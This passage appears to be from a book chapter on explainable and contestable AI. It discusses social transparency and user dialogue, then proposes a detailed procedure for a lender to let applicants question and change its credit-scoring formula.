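Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl think explanations should also cover the people who work with a system. In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), they describe "social transparency", in which users record who did what, when and why in notes attached to an AI's output. If an AI suggests a price to a salesperson, for example, the salesperson can see whether colleagues accepted similar suggestions and why. The method doesn't change the model, and it works whether or not anyone can interpret the model's inner workings.

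Ehsan and Riedl report that in a study of people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, these notes helped them adjust their trust to the AI's performance and gave them information they could use to contest its output. The lender could keep similar notes for its clerks, with an extra column for what happened afterwards:

| Who | What | When | Why | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
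| Senior clerk | Overruled a refusal at 42 points | 3 March | Four years of credit history abroad | Loan repaid |
| New clerk | Upheld a refusal at 48 points | 9 April | Irregular income | Unknown, because there was no loan |

Unlike the formula, the first note gives a clerk a reason to take a second look at applicants who have recently arrived from abroad. The last column needs care because it will never show mistaken refusals as mistakes. Clerks may also copy a senior colleague's bad habit, so they should record their own view of an application before they read anyone else's.

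Social transparency adds something missing from Bao and Zeng's framework. Users who can see what people at the lender did, and why, don't have to rely on what the lender says about itself. Applicants would need a version of the notes without personal details.

### From talking to changing something

In *Social Explainable AI*, a research meeting report (not the later handbook of the same title), Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023) complain that XAI research seldom involves users. Reviews of the field group users and propose an explanation for each group, but few systems let users shape an explanation as it is given.

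*Developing Explanations Together*, the website of the Transregio 318 research programme, describes workshops and a graffiti project intended to start a dialogue about language and AI with residents of Sieker, a district of Bielefeld. The researchers want to hear the residents' experiences and questions as well as present their own work. However, the residents are not users of a system the researchers made, so the dialogue is not about contesting a system's decisions or changing a product.

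If nothing about the system can change, users have little reason to spend time discussing it with its maker. Before inviting anyone, a maker should decide which parts of the system are open to change, and then record any changes to it alongside changes in users' trust and understanding. If trust rises but the system stays the same, users may have found the system sound, or the maker may have won them over through charm.

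### A procedure for the lender

**Whom to invite.** The lender draws 16 people by lot from the past year's applicants: eight whom it refused, four whom it approved, and four who had recently moved from abroad, since the trial showed that their scores are often too low. It pays them for their time and excludes anyone with an application in progress, who might be afraid to complain. Two clerks and a debt adviser join them. The credit manager must attend every meeting so that someone present can promise changes. Someone from outside the lender chairs. The group meets every three months, and half its members change each year, so that some remember earlier meetings but the group stays independent of the lender.

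Before the first meeting, the lender gives members the formula, the four counts from the trial, an account of who chose the weights and the bar, and a list of what it will not change. At the meeting, the credit manager explains how much each feature counts and why. Members then explain the score in their own words, and the manager corrects the lender's documents wherever several members have misread them.

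**How to record and answer objections.** The chair writes down each objection in the member's own words. The lender names a person responsible for it and has 60 days to make a change, refuse with reasons, or say what evidence it still needs. The member who objected then records whether the reply dealt with the objection. The lender publishes all of this without names. After the first meeting, the record might look like this:

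| Objection | What the lender checked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I had a good credit record before I moved here, and you ignored it." | The trial results for newcomers, with history abroad included | Changed: history abroad now counts |
| "You turn away people who would repay." | The cost of approving everyone below 50 | Refused: it would have lost €138,000 in the trial |
| "Two of my late payments weren't late." | Nothing yet, because this concerns one person's record | Passed to the complaints clerk, with a reply due in 14 days |

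The first objection shows how a dialogue can reveal missing information. In the trial, the model would have refused 40 newcomers, 32 of whom repaid. Approving all 40 would have lost €1,600, because the eight unpaid loans cost more than the others earned. But a newcomer who scores 42 would reach 50 if the lender counted four years of history from abroad. Suppose the lender obtains these records and finds that 25 of the 40 would now pass, of whom 22 repaid. Approving those 25 would have earned €1,400. The lender already had the trial results, but needed someone who had moved to point out the missing history. Because the group is so small, the lender should keep checking whether the gain lasts.

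The second objection ends in disagreement. The lender has given a reason, but the objector may think that a lender should accept lower profits to turn away fewer good borrowers. This should be recorded as a dispute about goals, so that a regulator or a journalist can take it up.

To test whether the dialogue worked, members predict before each answer is due whether the lender will make a change, refuse or ask for more evidence. People who have never attended also predict the lender's answers. If members come to understand the lender, as Bao and Zeng expect, they should predict its answers more accurately than the others. Sixteen people are too few to detect a modest difference from one set of predictions, so the lender should collect predictions over several meetings and treat the result as a rough guide.

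The lender can test the published record on more people by showing 128 outsiders an account of an invented lender. Half of them read a version in which the invented lender answers objections and keeps its promises, and the other half read a version in which it is just as polite but does neither. If both groups trust the invented lender equally, readers are responding to the tone, and the record needs to show more plainly which promises were kept and which were broken.

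The lender should publish the signs of failure before the first meeting, when it doesn't yet know which of them will be embarrassing:

- It misses more than one deadline in ten or breaks a promise without giving a reason.
- A year passes without a change, although its own checks supported some of the objections.
- Members say they trust the lender more, but they can't predict its answers any better than outsiders can.
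- Members whose objections it refused stop coming, while the others stay.

The chair, not the lender, decides whether any of these has happened. If one has, the lender says so in its letters to applicants and stops citing the dialogue as a reason to trust it.
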